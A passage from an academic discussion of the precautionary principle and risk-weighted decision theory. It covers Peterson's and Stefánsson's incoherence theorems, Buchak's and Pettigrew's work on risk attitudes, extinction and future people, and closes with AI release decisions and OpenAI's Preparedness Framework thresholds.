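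A defender can easily avoid this problem by dropping the claim that acts equally likely to end in catastrophe are equally good, since caution about catastrophe gives her no reason to ignore how many people would die.

Peterson's other theorem is harder to escape. It has four premises:

1. Precaution: if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, neither of them negligibly unlikely, and one act is sufficiently more likely to do so, we should prefer the other.
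2. Trade-offs: if we make a good result less likely and a less good but non-fatal result more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for this.
3. Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever the state of the world, we should not prefer the other.
4. Ordering: we can compare any two acts, and our preferences are transitive.

He proved that these are inconsistent and concluded that the precautionary principle must be given up. He deliberately left "negligibly" and "sufficiently" vague, and thought this version of the principle so weak that no advocate could reasonably reject it.

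The philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends the principle, rejects the trade-off premise as stated. He imagines a policymaker who can sort outcomes only into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and her evidence for each only into strong, some, minimal and merely possible. She could only choose arbitrarily how much more credible a catastrophe would have to become to exactly cancel out a better chance of an excellent outcome. This objection is reasonable in the situations the principle is meant for, but it counts only against the claim that the trade-off is exact.

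### Trade-offs in small steps

Stefánsson's trade-off premise requires only that better prospects in other respects can offset, or more than offset, some increase in the likelihood of catastrophe. We can often judge this without numbers, just as we can tell that one suitcase is heavier than another without weighing either.

Suppose the company can release its technology in any number of cities from one to a hundred. Each extra city makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, but not "sufficiently" so, and brings enough benefit to make up for the added danger. By transitivity, releasing it in a hundred cities is at least as good as releasing it in one. But a catastrophe is sufficiently more likely with a hundred cities than with one, so by the precaution premise the company must prefer one. The company ran into the same conflict when it treated close chances of catastrophe as tied.

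Stefánsson's proof is a general version of this argument. It drops Peterson's dominance premise and replaces transitivity with the weaker requirement that preferences don't run in a circle. It assumes that we can keep making a catastrophe more likely until the difference in likelihood is large enough for the principle to apply. He thinks defenders of the principle have to grant this, because otherwise the principle would never apply.

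A defender could stop the chain by saying that, at some level of danger, no benefit justifies a further increase. Stefánsson considers a second version of the principle that sets such a threshold, like the company's cap of 1 in 10,000. Under this version, if two acts could lead to equally bad catastrophes and only one has a chance of catastrophe above the threshold, we should prefer the other. Someone who follows it can have transitive preferences and accept trade-offs below the threshold.

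This version also shows that Peterson was wrong to think every advocate must accept his version. If two acts have chances of catastrophe of 0.003 and 0.005, both exceed the cap, so the threshold rule doesn't require the company to prefer the safer one.

Stefánsson proves that the threshold rule, combined with trade-offs below the threshold, violates what he calls sub-alternative dominance. This condition says that if two options can be divided into matching parts, and one option is at least as good in every part, then it is at least as good overall. For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in every season should prefer Boston overall. The condition doesn't hold when the parts affect one another, so Stefánsson applies it only where they don't. A person may prefer a few drinks to none on each evening of the year, for instance, and still prefer never drinking to drinking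 every evening.

Suppose the company sells two unrelated products. Each comes in a plain version with a 0.00004 chance of causing a catastrophe and a more useful version with a 0.00008 chance. Both chances are under the cap, so the company prefers the useful version of each product. But the two useful versions together have a chance of about 0.00016, which is over the cap, while the two plain versions together have a chance of about 0.00008. The company must therefore prefer the two plain versions together, even though it prefers the useful version of each product considered separately.

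A defender can give up sub-alternative dominance much more easily than transitivity. As with the thousand releases, a cap on each product separately doesn't limit the total danger. Stefánsson accepts that coherence may not require the condition, and puts more weight on the practical problem. A regulator with a threshold rule can't safely approve farm chemicals one at a time. She would have to consider every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval together. Under expected utility theory she has much less need to do this, because when chances are small, the danger from two unrelated products is almost exactly the sum of their separate dangers. With a threshold rule, she could instead give each chemical a share of the total danger allowed, but she would have to decide how much to reserve for chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

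### Whether defenders have to accept trade-offs

Boyer-Kassem more simply rejects the trade-off premise. He argues that people single out fatal outcomes because they think no ordinary benefit could compensate for them. So anyone who accepts the precautionary principle in Peterson's sense already denies that catastrophes and ordinary goods are commensurable, which Boyer-Kassem thinks the premise assumes.

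Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, stood by his conclusion but acknowledged that the intuition behind the trade-off premise is at odds with the principle. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, took this as support for his view that the theorem can't show that the principle's defenders are incoherent, only that they reject one of the theorem's premises. The theorem does show where the principle departs from cost-benefit analysis.

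Boyer-Kassem is right about the logic, but his position is hard to accept. Someone who rejects all trade-offs, even in Stefánsson's weaker sense, has the same problem as the company that gave up its staff lunches to pay for one more safety test. Stefánsson calls the view too implausible to deserve serious discussion. That is rather dismissive, but he can point out that Steel and many other defenders of precautionary rules also reject the view. These defenders have to give up something else, and Steel has told Stefánsson that he takes the results to show which principles of standard decision theory he must reject.

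Stefánsson also holds that incommensurable goods allow some trade-offs. He imagines measuring the pleasure and freedom in a life on scales from 1 to 10. There may be no fact about whether a life with 4 units of pleasure and 6 of freedom is better than one with 6 of pleasure and 4 of freedom. But a life with 10 units of pleasure and 2 of freedom could still be at least as good as one with 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom.

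Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's formulation of precaution compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a repair team choosing between two methods of fixing a leak at a nuclear plant. For illustration, suppose the first method would kill the team in one scenario, with a probability of 0.02, and the second would kill it in any of ten scenarios, each with a probability of 0.01. If a probability of 0.02 counts as sufficiently higher than 0.01, Peterson's formulation favours the second method, although its total chance of killing the team is 0.10.

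Stefánsson replies that scenarios with the same result should count as one. This solves the repair team case, but not the case of a vaccine that might cause either heart failure or kidney failure. Because of such cases, he suggests applying Peterson's version only where there is clearly one fatal outcome. Peterson answers that the advice of some traditional decision theories also depends on how we divide the possibilities. Boyer-Kassem asks which division is correct, and why. His question is fair, because Smith found the same problem when he divided the poisoned pills more finely.

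Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, while the precautionary principle matters most when nobody can write one. His examples, taken from other writers, include chlorofluorocarbons, which turned out to damage the ozone layer, and the cattle disease BSE, which turned out to be linked to a fatal brain disease in people. Peterson replies that his theorem assumes only that someone with more information could rank the outcomes by likelihood and desirability, not that the decision-maker can. Boyer-Kassem accepts this for likelihood but not for desirability. Stefánsson claims less for his own results than Peterson does, and doesn't apply them to people who can't compare any likelihoods. In *Comment*, Boyer-Kassem uses the theory of how groups combine their members' judgements to argue that the scope of Stefánsson's results is narrower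 still.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, tries to show that neither ignorance nor incommensurable values can save the precautionary principle. He allows for events that cannot be ranked by likelihood, and replaces preferences with judgements about which acts are acceptable. For instance, someone torn between patriotism and pacifism may find two acts acceptable without thinking them equally good.

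According to his trade-off premise, there is at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, including exactly one catastrophe, where one act is sufficiently more likely than the other to lead to the catastrophe but is still acceptable. His precaution premise implies that such an act is never acceptable. The two premises contradict each other without any assumption about dominance or ordering.

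Stewart's theorem shows that the conflict doesn't depend on ranking every pair of acts. But it gives a defender little reason to give up the principle, because the trade-off premise is a counterexample to her rule. Stewart describes this premise as weaker than Stefánsson's, and in most respects it is. It is stronger in one respect, because it requires the increase in danger to be "sufficient", while Stefánsson's allows it to be tiny. Someone could accept adding each extra city to the company's release but deny that releasing in a hundred cities could ever be acceptable when the alternative was one. Stefánsson's theorem shows that such a person's preferences are cyclic, but Stewart's is no objection to her view.

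Stewart also suggests a way to keep some precaution. The decision-maker first keeps only the acts that have the highest expected utility under at least one probability she considers possible, then applies maxmin expected utility to those acts. If the chance of catastrophe is between 0.0001 and 0.002, Release is best at the lower end and Hold at the upper end, so both acts remain and the company chooses Hold under maxmin.

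With more than two acts, this order of steps can remove a safe option. Suppose exactly one of two designs has a flaw, and the company has no idea which. Releasing the sound design is worth 10, releasing the flawed one is worth −10, and releasing neither is worth −1. Whatever probability the company considers, at least one design has an expected utility of 0 or more. Releasing neither is therefore never best and is eliminated, although maxmin expected utility alone would have chosen it. If releasing the flawed design were worth −5,000, releasing neither would be best at even odds and would survive, so the problem is less likely to arise with catastrophes than with ordinary losses.

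Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order. Their rule is to avoid catastrophe first and maximise expected utility second, which brings back the difficulties of lexical priority. Buchak argues that precaution should rest on aversion to risk, not on ignorance of probabilities.

### Which dangers are plausible

Without some filter, the precautionary principle would require precautions against every far-fetched danger. When we know the probabilities, a de minimis threshold can rule out dangers that are too unlikely. When we don't, a defender of the principle can ask for an explanation of how the harm would come about. In one version that Boyer-Kassem quotes from Steel's book, we should restrict an activity only if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" by which it could lead to a catastrophe.

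Maximin badly needs such a filter. If every catastrophe that anyone can imagine counts, Hold could end in disaster too, because humanity might have needed the technology to deflect an asteroid. Maximin might then rank the two acts equally. To choose Hold, the company has to dismiss the asteroid story and take the story about a failed release seriously. It can try to do this by checking whether each step from the act to the catastrophe fits what scientists know, even if it can't say how likely the steps are.

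Requiring a plausible mechanism before taking precautions excludes some real dangers. When companies first sold chlorofluorocarbons, nobody had explained how they might damage the ozone layer, so a regulator who applied this test would have approved them. The test can also admit too much. Scientists understand how an asteroid could cause a mass extinction this afternoon, but that is no reason to change our plans for the day. A plausible mechanism is a reason to investigate a danger, but how much we should give up to avoid it still depends on at least a rough judgement of how likely it is.

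### Waiting and keeping options open

A company that doesn't know the probabilities may be able to find out more before it decides. Stefánsson raises the objection that postponing a decision is just choosing one of the options, since a company that waits is holding, at least for now. He replies that we can also see postponing as a decision not to formulate the choice until better evidence comes in.

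Whether to wait for more evidence depends partly on what happens in the meantime. While the company waits, nobody faces the danger of its technology, but a government that waits for better climate science allows emissions to continue. According to Carter and Peterson's *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, the principle's core idea is that preventive action is sometimes more appropriate than waiting for more information. A person can consistently want the government to act before the evidence is complete and the company to wait until it has more.

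Expected utility theory often supports waiting without any special rule. Suppose the technology has either no chance of causing a catastrophe or a 0.01 chance, and the company can find out which by running a test that reduces its payoff by 1 unit. If the company thinks the two equally likely, releasing the technology now is worth about −15 and never releasing it is worth 0. Testing first, and releasing only if the technology is safe, is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

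Maxmin expected utility can give the opposite advice. If the company can't rule out any probability that the technology is dangerous, the lowest expected utility of testing is −1, because it might pay for the test and learn that the technology is dangerous. Holding permanently is worth 0, so the company never runs the test. It will pay for the test only if it is sure that the probability of danger is below 0.9. Under this rule, severe ignorance stops the company from testing, even though it seems to need the test more when it knows less.

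If waiting is impossible or would mean losing too much, Stefánsson suggests valuing flexibility and choosing an act that leaves room to respond to later evidence. Holding a technology usually does this better than releasing it, since the company can release it next year but may not be able to recall it once others have copied it. This advantage disappears if the opportunity won't last, as when a pandemic is already spreading. A trial in one city may be a good compromise if the danger grows with the number of users and the company can withdraw the product. If a single copy could cause the catastrophe, a trial is nearly as dangerous as a full release and brings only a small part of the benefit.

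## Choosing for the people who bear the risk

A company that releases a dangerous technology takes most of the risk on behalf of other people. At a 0.001 chance of catastrophe, the company releases the technology if it maximises expected utility, but narrowly decides against it if it follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². Buchak thinks a rational person can have either attitude to risk, so her theory of individual choice doesn't determine which one the company should use when the people who might die have no say. Expected utility theory avoids this question by allowing only one attitude, but anyone who allows several needs a moral principle to choose between them.

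### The most cautious reasonable attitude

Buchak's Risk Principle is that when we choose for someone else, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise presume the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person could have. She wants nobody to be able to fault us for the risks we took on their behalf, and nobody can reasonably complain that a risk was too great if even the most cautious reasonable person would accept it.

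She contrasts this with buying ice cream for a friend. We can go by a vague memory that he once chose vanilla, because no flavour is the default. With risk, she thinks caution is the default. A driver who discovers that her car's rear seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway. She doesn't need their permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to ride without them. Buchak admits that she can't explain this asymmetry. Someone who misses out on a better life because we were timid might seem to have a complaint too.

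She suggests, as a rough guess, that the limit of reasonable caution is to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. The risk function r(p) = p^2.5 comes close to this, giving the worse half 82% of the weight, the worst 5% of outcomes 12%, and the worst 1% about 2.5%. Maximin exceeds the limit because it gives the better outcomes no weight.

Buchak applies the principle to a simple model of climate policy. An industrious policy allows any level of emissions and has a 0.05 chance of leading to 6 degrees of warming. A precautionary policy limits emissions and cuts the chance to 0.01. That warming is worth −10,000 to future people and −1,000 to present people. If it doesn't happen, the industrious policy is worth 500 to everyone and the precautionary policy is worth 0.

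| Policy | Present people, expected utility | Present people, r(p) = p^2.5 | Future people, expected utility | Future people, r(p) = p^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrious | 425 | 320 | −25 | −764 |
| Precautionary | −10 | −25 | −100 | −248 |

If everyone maximises expected utility, both groups prefer the industrious policy. If future people are cautious enough to have the risk function p^2.5, they strongly prefer the precautionary one. We don't know their attitudes to risk, so Buchak presumes that they are this cautious. She doesn't assume that they share present people's attitudes, because they never authorised us to decide for them and we have no good evidence that they will resemble us. They will be at least as numerous as present people and have more at stake, so she thinks their preferences should count at least as much. She concludes that climate policy should give much more weight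 to the worse outcomes.

In her example, the result depends heavily on the presumption. Suppose the two groups are the same size, present people maximise expected utility, and we add up each group's gains and losses. Under precaution, future people then gain about 516 and present people lose 435. If future people had the milder attitude p², they would gain only 325, and the industrious policy would be better. Buchak leaves open how to combine the groups' preferences, but this simple method favours precaution only if future people outnumber present people or have an attitude close to the limit of what she considers reasonable.

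Buchak's argument combines her general rule with a moral premise about whose attitude to risk to use, so it doesn't need a special rule for catastrophe. A large enough benefit can therefore still outweigh the risk. Even these cautious future people would prefer unrestricted industry if it were worth more than about 1,090 instead of 500. Buchak says her rule also satisfies the ordinary principles of decision-making that Peterson found inconsistent with the precautionary principle.

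But her guess about the limit of reasonable caution barely restricts how much weight a rare catastrophe can get. With p^2.5, Release is worth about −2.5, so the company should hold unless it can reduce the chance of catastrophe below about 1 in 1,250. The function 1 − √(1 − p) also stays within the five-to-one limit, since it gives the worse half only about 2.4 times the weight of the better half. But with this function, the company should hold unless the chance is below about 1 in 251,000. The company can't presume the most cautious reasonable attitude until someone says how much weight a reasonable person could give to a 1 in 1,000 disaster.

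### When caution favours extinction

Longtermism is the view that our most urgent priority is to ensure that humanity has a long and good future. The usual argument is that reducing the risk of extinction has enormous expected value. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that the conclusion changes if we combine longtermist values with Buchak's rule, because a long future might be miserable and extinction would prevent that.

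He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. If 10 billion people live that well for a billion years, the total is 10¹⁹. A future in which they suffer just as intensely is worth −10¹⁹. The last column of the table shows the weight each future gets under Buchak's rule if the risk function is p^1.5.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight with r(p) = p^1.5 |
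|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | about 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount through peaceful means. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. In terms of expected utility, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion years of happy life, because a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one.

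With p^1.5, the extra chance of misery lowers the total by about 15 million units. The extra chance of a long happy future adds about 5 million, and the extra chance of the mediocre future adds another 1.5 million. The Happy Future Fund therefore makes things worse by about 9 million units, and the Quiet End Foundation makes them better by about the same amount. Pettigrew describes this attitude as only moderately cautious. Someone who has it would take a sure 36 units over an even chance of 100 or nothing.

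However, the result comes mainly from how little weight p^1.5 gives the long happy future. It divides that weight by about 316, and increases the weight on the long miserable future by only half. The function (p + p²)/2 gives the long miserable future the same weight as p^1.5 does and is almost as cautious about even gambles, valuing an even chance of 100 at 37.5. But it only halves the weight on the long happy future, so the Happy Future Fund comes out ahead by about 490 million units. Both functions meet all of Buchak's formal conditions. A survey showing that most people are moderately risk averse wouldn't be enough to determine which function describes them better.

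Pettigrew shows that his result holds under large changes in the probability of extinction and in the donor's influence over it. The result depends more on what counts as good. If art and science made the long happy future about three times as valuable, and their absence didn't make the miserable future worse, a donor whose risk function is p^1.5 would switch to the Happy Future Fund. The same donor soon switches if both charities also spend money on improving whatever future there is, though more cautious donors take longer to switch.

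So far the conclusion applies only to donors who are cautious themselves. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch. If the leader falls, they will all fall and be badly injured. The climbers agree on the probabilities and on how good or bad each outcome would be, but five would go on and three would turn back. The leader has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests giving extra weight to the more cautious attitudes of the people a choice affects.

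Pettigrew doesn't accept Buchak's principle as it stands, because it would forbid a risk even if there were only a one in a million chance that the person affected would reject it. He prefers to combine all the attitudes people might have, giving more weight to the cautious ones, and only where the choice might cause harm. He thinks most people are cautious and will probably remain so, which means that on his view even a bold donor might have to support the Quiet End Foundation. He doesn't tell anyone to do this. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and that many readers will take the argument to refute the longtermists' values.

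In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) reports that Buchak used her rule in a 2019 lecture to argue that we should spend money on averting extinction before improving the health of people alive today, and on improving their health before trying to make a wonderful future more likely. Her rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, so its advice about extinction depends on whether we include any outcome worse than extinction.

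In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) argue that a cautious person should oppose hastening extinction even if she accepts Pettigrew's values. She could instead work against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. In Pettigrew's model, the Quiet End Foundation reduces the probability of a long miserable future by only about one in a trillion. A project that moved the same probability to the mediocre future would be worth about 15 million units, compared with 9 million for the Quiet End Foundation.

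They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. People want children, and a voluntary movement would need everyone to take part. Less peaceful means, such as war, could leave survivors in the kind of future the cautious person fears. This is a good practical reply, but it doesn't settle whether peaceful extinction would be better if someone could arrange it.

Their last example raises a problem for Buchak's rule itself. Suppose two planets are inhabited, and civilisation has a 0.7 chance of becoming a utopia on both and a 0.3 chance of becoming a dystopia on both. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble on a single planet is worth −2, so humanity prefers extinction. It can die out now, or wait to find out whether it can reach the other planet and end civilisation there too. The chance that it can is 0.5.

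If humanity dies out now, the other planet's gamble remains, so this option is worth −2. Waiting offers an even chance of ending both civilisations, worth 0, and an even chance of being left with the gamble, worth −2. Yet under Buchak's rule, waiting is worth −15.5. Adding an even chance of something better makes waiting worse than dying out now, because the new middling outcome takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia. This violates independence, as the Allais choices did, but it is harder to defend because the chance of being able to prevent a gamble that humanity considers unacceptable becomes a reason not to wait.

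### Whether to defer to other people's attitudes

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question why we should use other people's attitudes to risk at all. We may have to use them if we are those people's elected representatives or legal proxies. But on Buchak's view, a person's attitude to risk reflects her own judgement about how to pursue her goals, so it isn't clear why someone else should adopt that judgement when trying to do what is best for her.

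Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have a simpler explanation of the climbing case, which is that the leader has a duty not to expose the others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This duty also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know the patient's general attitude to risk. They claim only that the duty fits common intuitions better than Pettigrew's principle, not that it exists. If it does exist, it counts against Release because the public hasn't agreed to the danger, and nobody needs to investigate the public's risk functions to establish this.

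Choosing for several people raises another difficulty. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) uses the Allais choices to build a case about two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who have the same utilities for money and the same cautious attitude to risk. Someone draws one of 100 tickets at random, and we choose which policy determines Afryea's and Beom-seok's prizes.

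| Ticket | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 89 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |
| 90 to 99 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million |
| 100 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea nothing, Beom-seok $1 million |

Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer the first policy. It gives Afryea a sure $1 million instead of a gamble with a small chance of nothing, and Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. But whichever ticket comes up, both policies give out the same two prizes. Someone who cares only about how good the outcomes are, not who gets which prize, has no reason to prefer either policy.

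Mogensen thinks that respect for people's attitudes requires the first policy, because it is the only one we could justify to both of them. If he is right, we should first work out how each person values her own prospects and then combine those values. Pettigrew instead combines people's attitudes into one risk function and applies it to the total welfare in each outcome, which makes the two policies tie.

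Pettigrew answers in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we have to justify to the people affected our choice of attitude to risk, but not necessarily the act itself. Utilitarianism tells us to value total welfare, but not which attitude to take when we are uncertain how to achieve it, so we can adopt their attitude. He accepts that a utilitarian may then act against everyone's wishes. Suppose Asa and Bea would each prefer a sure 2 units of welfare to an even chance of 5 or nothing, and that a gamble will certainly give 5 to one of them and nothing to the other. The total is 5 with the gamble and 4 without it, so a utilitarian gambles.

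That position is consistent, but it shows Asa and Bea very little respect. Mogensen points out that we could give the same defence whatever their attitudes were. The total is 5 however their gamble turns out, so even the most cautious risk function favours taking it. We could truthfully tell them that we used their own attitude, but that would make no difference to them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use a case like Mogensen's to argue instead that people's preferences about risk don't reflect what is best for them. That would remove one reason to defer to those preferences.

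### Choices that affect who will exist

Climate policy affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so over time different policies lead to different people being born. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that this makes it unworkable to combine the attitudes of everyone affected, because the choice of policy can also determine what those attitudes are.

In one of their examples, a woman can have a child in her twenties or a different child in her thirties. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would be sure of a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other.

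We might avoid the circle by judging each child's prospects only by that child's own attitude to risk. They reply with a case in which parents choose between living in a suburb and a city. In either place, their child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and life in the suburb is slightly better in both cases. But suburban children grow up cautious, and city children grow up to love risk. The city child's prospects look better by that child's own attitude than the suburban child's do by theirs, so by this standard the parents must choose the city, even though it makes the child's life slightly worse however things turn out.

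Buchak's presumption avoids these two puzzles if we know nothing about the attitudes of the people we might create, because we then presume the same attitude for all of them. It doesn't avoid Mogensen's objection. If we respect people by considering how each of them values her own prospects, we need a value for each person's prospects. Someone who will exist only in some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so Buchak's formula can't assign a value to her prospects as a whole.

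Mogensen considers several ways around this. We could assign people a welfare of zero in outcomes where they don't exist, but he finds this as incredible as assigning a temperature to logic. We could count only people who are certain to exist, but then respect for people's attitudes would have almost no bearing on the distant future. Or we could value each person's prospects on the assumption that she exists, and then adjust for the chance that she doesn't.

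The last suggestion also has a problem. The natural way to allow for that chance is to use Buchak's rule a second time, but her rule can give a different answer when we group the outcomes, as it did when Thoma and Weisberg applied it to a whole life. Using the rule in two stages can therefore misrepresent how a person values her own prospects, even if she is certain to exist. Mogensen concludes that no known way of combining people's attitudes gives acceptable results when a choice affects who exists and also respects those attitudes when it doesn't.

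His objection weakens the argument from respect most where Buchak and Pettigrew want to use it. Few of the people who will live in 200 years are certain to exist whatever happens to the climate, so any duty to be cautious for their sake needs another basis, such as how bad it would be for anyone to live in a ruined world. The company's case is different if its technology could cause a catastrophe next year, since almost everyone at risk is already alive and can complain that the company imposed its own attitude to risk on them.

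### Equal shares of danger

Even if everyone affected exists and has the same attitude to risk, we still have to decide how to distribute the risk among them. Stefánsson imagines that Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract new ones. Losing one would be a tragedy, but losing both would be a catastrophe for the village. He compares option A with B, and then C with D. The expected number of deaths is one in all four options.

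| Option | What happens | Ann's chance of dying | Bob's chance of dying | Chance that both die | Chance that they share the same fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Either only Ann or only Bob dies, with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Both die or neither does, with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | Ann certainly dies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Each has an independent 0.5 chance of dying | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

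Someone who wants equal outcomes has a reason to prefer B to A, because Ann and Bob share the same fate under B. Someone who wants equal chances has a reason to prefer D to C, because C puts the whole risk on Ann. But only B and D might kill both doctors, and they are the more catastrophic options by Keeney's definition.

In 1980 Keeney analysed the conflict over equal chances. Suppose Ann's chance of dying is p, Bob's is 1 − p, and their deaths are independent. The chance that both die is then p(1 − p), which is 0 if Ann bears the whole risk, 0.09 if she bears nine tenths of it, and 0.25 if they share it equally. The more equally they share the risk, the more likely the village is to lose both doctors.

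Expected utility theory can't favour both fairness and avoiding catastrophe here if it considers only the number of deaths. Let f(k) be the badness of k deaths, with f(0) = 0. The expected badness of C is f(1), and that of D is f(1)/2 + f(2)/4. So D is better only if

$$f(2) < 2f(1)$$

This means the second death must be less bad than the first, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. B beats A under exactly the same condition. If the badness of k deaths is k^1.1, D has an expected badness of about 1.04, against 1 for C, so a planner would choose C and let Ann die for certain. With Rheinberger's estimate of k^0.84, D's expected badness is about 0.95, so the planner would choose D and share the risk. A planner who wants to be fair and also avoid catastrophe has to value fairness separately from the death toll.

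Adding up how each person values her own prospects doesn't help. With r(p) = p², a 0.5 chance of death counts as three quarters of a certain death, so sharing the risk counts as 1.5 deaths, while killing Ann for certain counts as one. Because each doctor is cautious about their own life, the sum makes it look better to put all the danger on one of them.

Option A avoids part of the conflict because it gives Ann and Bob equal chances and exactly one of them will die. So equal chances require a risk of losing both doctors only if nobody can arrange for one to be safe when the other is in danger. Equal outcomes are harder to achieve. If the expected number of deaths has to be one, guaranteeing equal outcomes requires an even chance that both doctors will die.

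Suppose a company faces a similar choice. It can test its technology in one of a hundred cities of equal size, with a 0.1 chance of killing everyone there, or release it in all of them at once, with a 0.001 chance of killing everyone in all hundred. The expected number of deaths is the same. Releasing it everywhere shares the danger equally but could kill everyone in every city. If the company picks the test city by lot, everyone still starts with a 0.001 chance of dying, but the technology can kill the people of only one city. After the draw, though, the people in the chosen city face a 0.1 chance of death, and they could reasonably ask why a fair draw gives the company the right to impose that risk on them.

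## Decisions to release AI systems

Suppose the company's technology is an AI system, and a rival is building a similar one with weaker safeguards. If the company holds back, there is a 0.05 probability that the rival will release its system instead, which would have a 0.01 chance of causing the same catastrophe. Hold then has a 0.0005 chance of catastrophe and an expected utility of −2.5. If a release by the company would keep the rival out of the market, Release still has an expected utility of 4.99.

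Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² now favours Release too. It preferred Hold by 0.015 when holding was safe, but the rival makes Hold much worse:

$$REU(\text{Hold}) = -5000 + 0.9995^2 \times 5000 \approx -5.00$$

A company that puts minimizing the chance of catastrophe first still holds the system back, because the chance is 0.0005 if it holds and 0.001 if it releases. A cap of 0.0001 on that chance rules out both acts.

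### Whose danger counts

These results include the danger from the rival's system as well as the company's own. The company could instead count only the catastrophes its own system might cause. Hold then has no chance of catastrophe, and the case is the same as the original example.

It also matters whether releasing the system changes the risk from the rival. Suppose the rival's system adds an independent 0.0005 chance of catastrophe whatever the company does, and two catastrophes would be no worse than one. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 0.0015 if the company releases its system and 0.0005 if it doesn't.

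| Rule | Only the company's own system counts | Total chance, if releasing keeps the rival out | Total chance, if the rival's danger stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Release (4.99 against 0) | Release (4.99 against −2.5) | Release (2.49 against −2.5) |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² | Hold (−0.015 against 0) | Release (−0.015 against −5.00) | Hold (−5.01 against −5.00) |
| Lowest chance first | Hold | Hold | Hold |
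| Cap of 1 in 10,000 | Hold | Neither | Neither |

In the last column, a rival will release a system if the company doesn't, but this gives the company no new reason to release. The danger from the rival's system exists whether or not the company releases, and it makes both acts worse by almost the same amount. A rival strengthens the case for release only if releasing would make the rival's system safer or less likely to appear.

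The people exposed to the danger have little reason to care whose system kills them, which is a good argument for counting the total chance of catastrophe. But that total depends on a guess about a competitor, and a company that wants to release has an interest in guessing high. If it put the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.03 instead of 0.01, Hold would carry a 0.0015 chance, and even the rule that puts the lowest chance first would require release. Two companies could each reason this way about the other and both release, although neither would have faced any danger if both had held.

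### What OpenAI requires at a threshold

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, decides whether a system is safe enough to release. It concerns "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Like Peterson's definition of catastrophe, this sets a threshold, but in casualties and dollars instead of utility. The Kaprun fire would fall well below it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no minimum number of victims for loss of control, which it defines to include anything an AI does on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

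OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability most closely if it meets five criteria. There must be an identifiable causal pathway to harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last two criteria resemble Posner's idea of a sudden break with what came before. The first resembles Steel's requirement of a plausible mechanism, and both would have missed the danger of chlorofluorocarbons. OpenAI partly compensates for this by also studying a second list of capabilities that don't yet meet all five criteria.

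Three areas currently pass: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A system reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping novices make known biological weapons. OpenAI then won't release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A system reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, and must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

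These thresholds measure what a system can do, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. A cap of 1 in 10,000 limits the chance of catastrophe that remains after all precautions. OpenAI attaches no probability to "sufficiently minimize", so one conscientious reader could accept a remaining chance of 1 in 1,000 while another insisted on 1 in a million.

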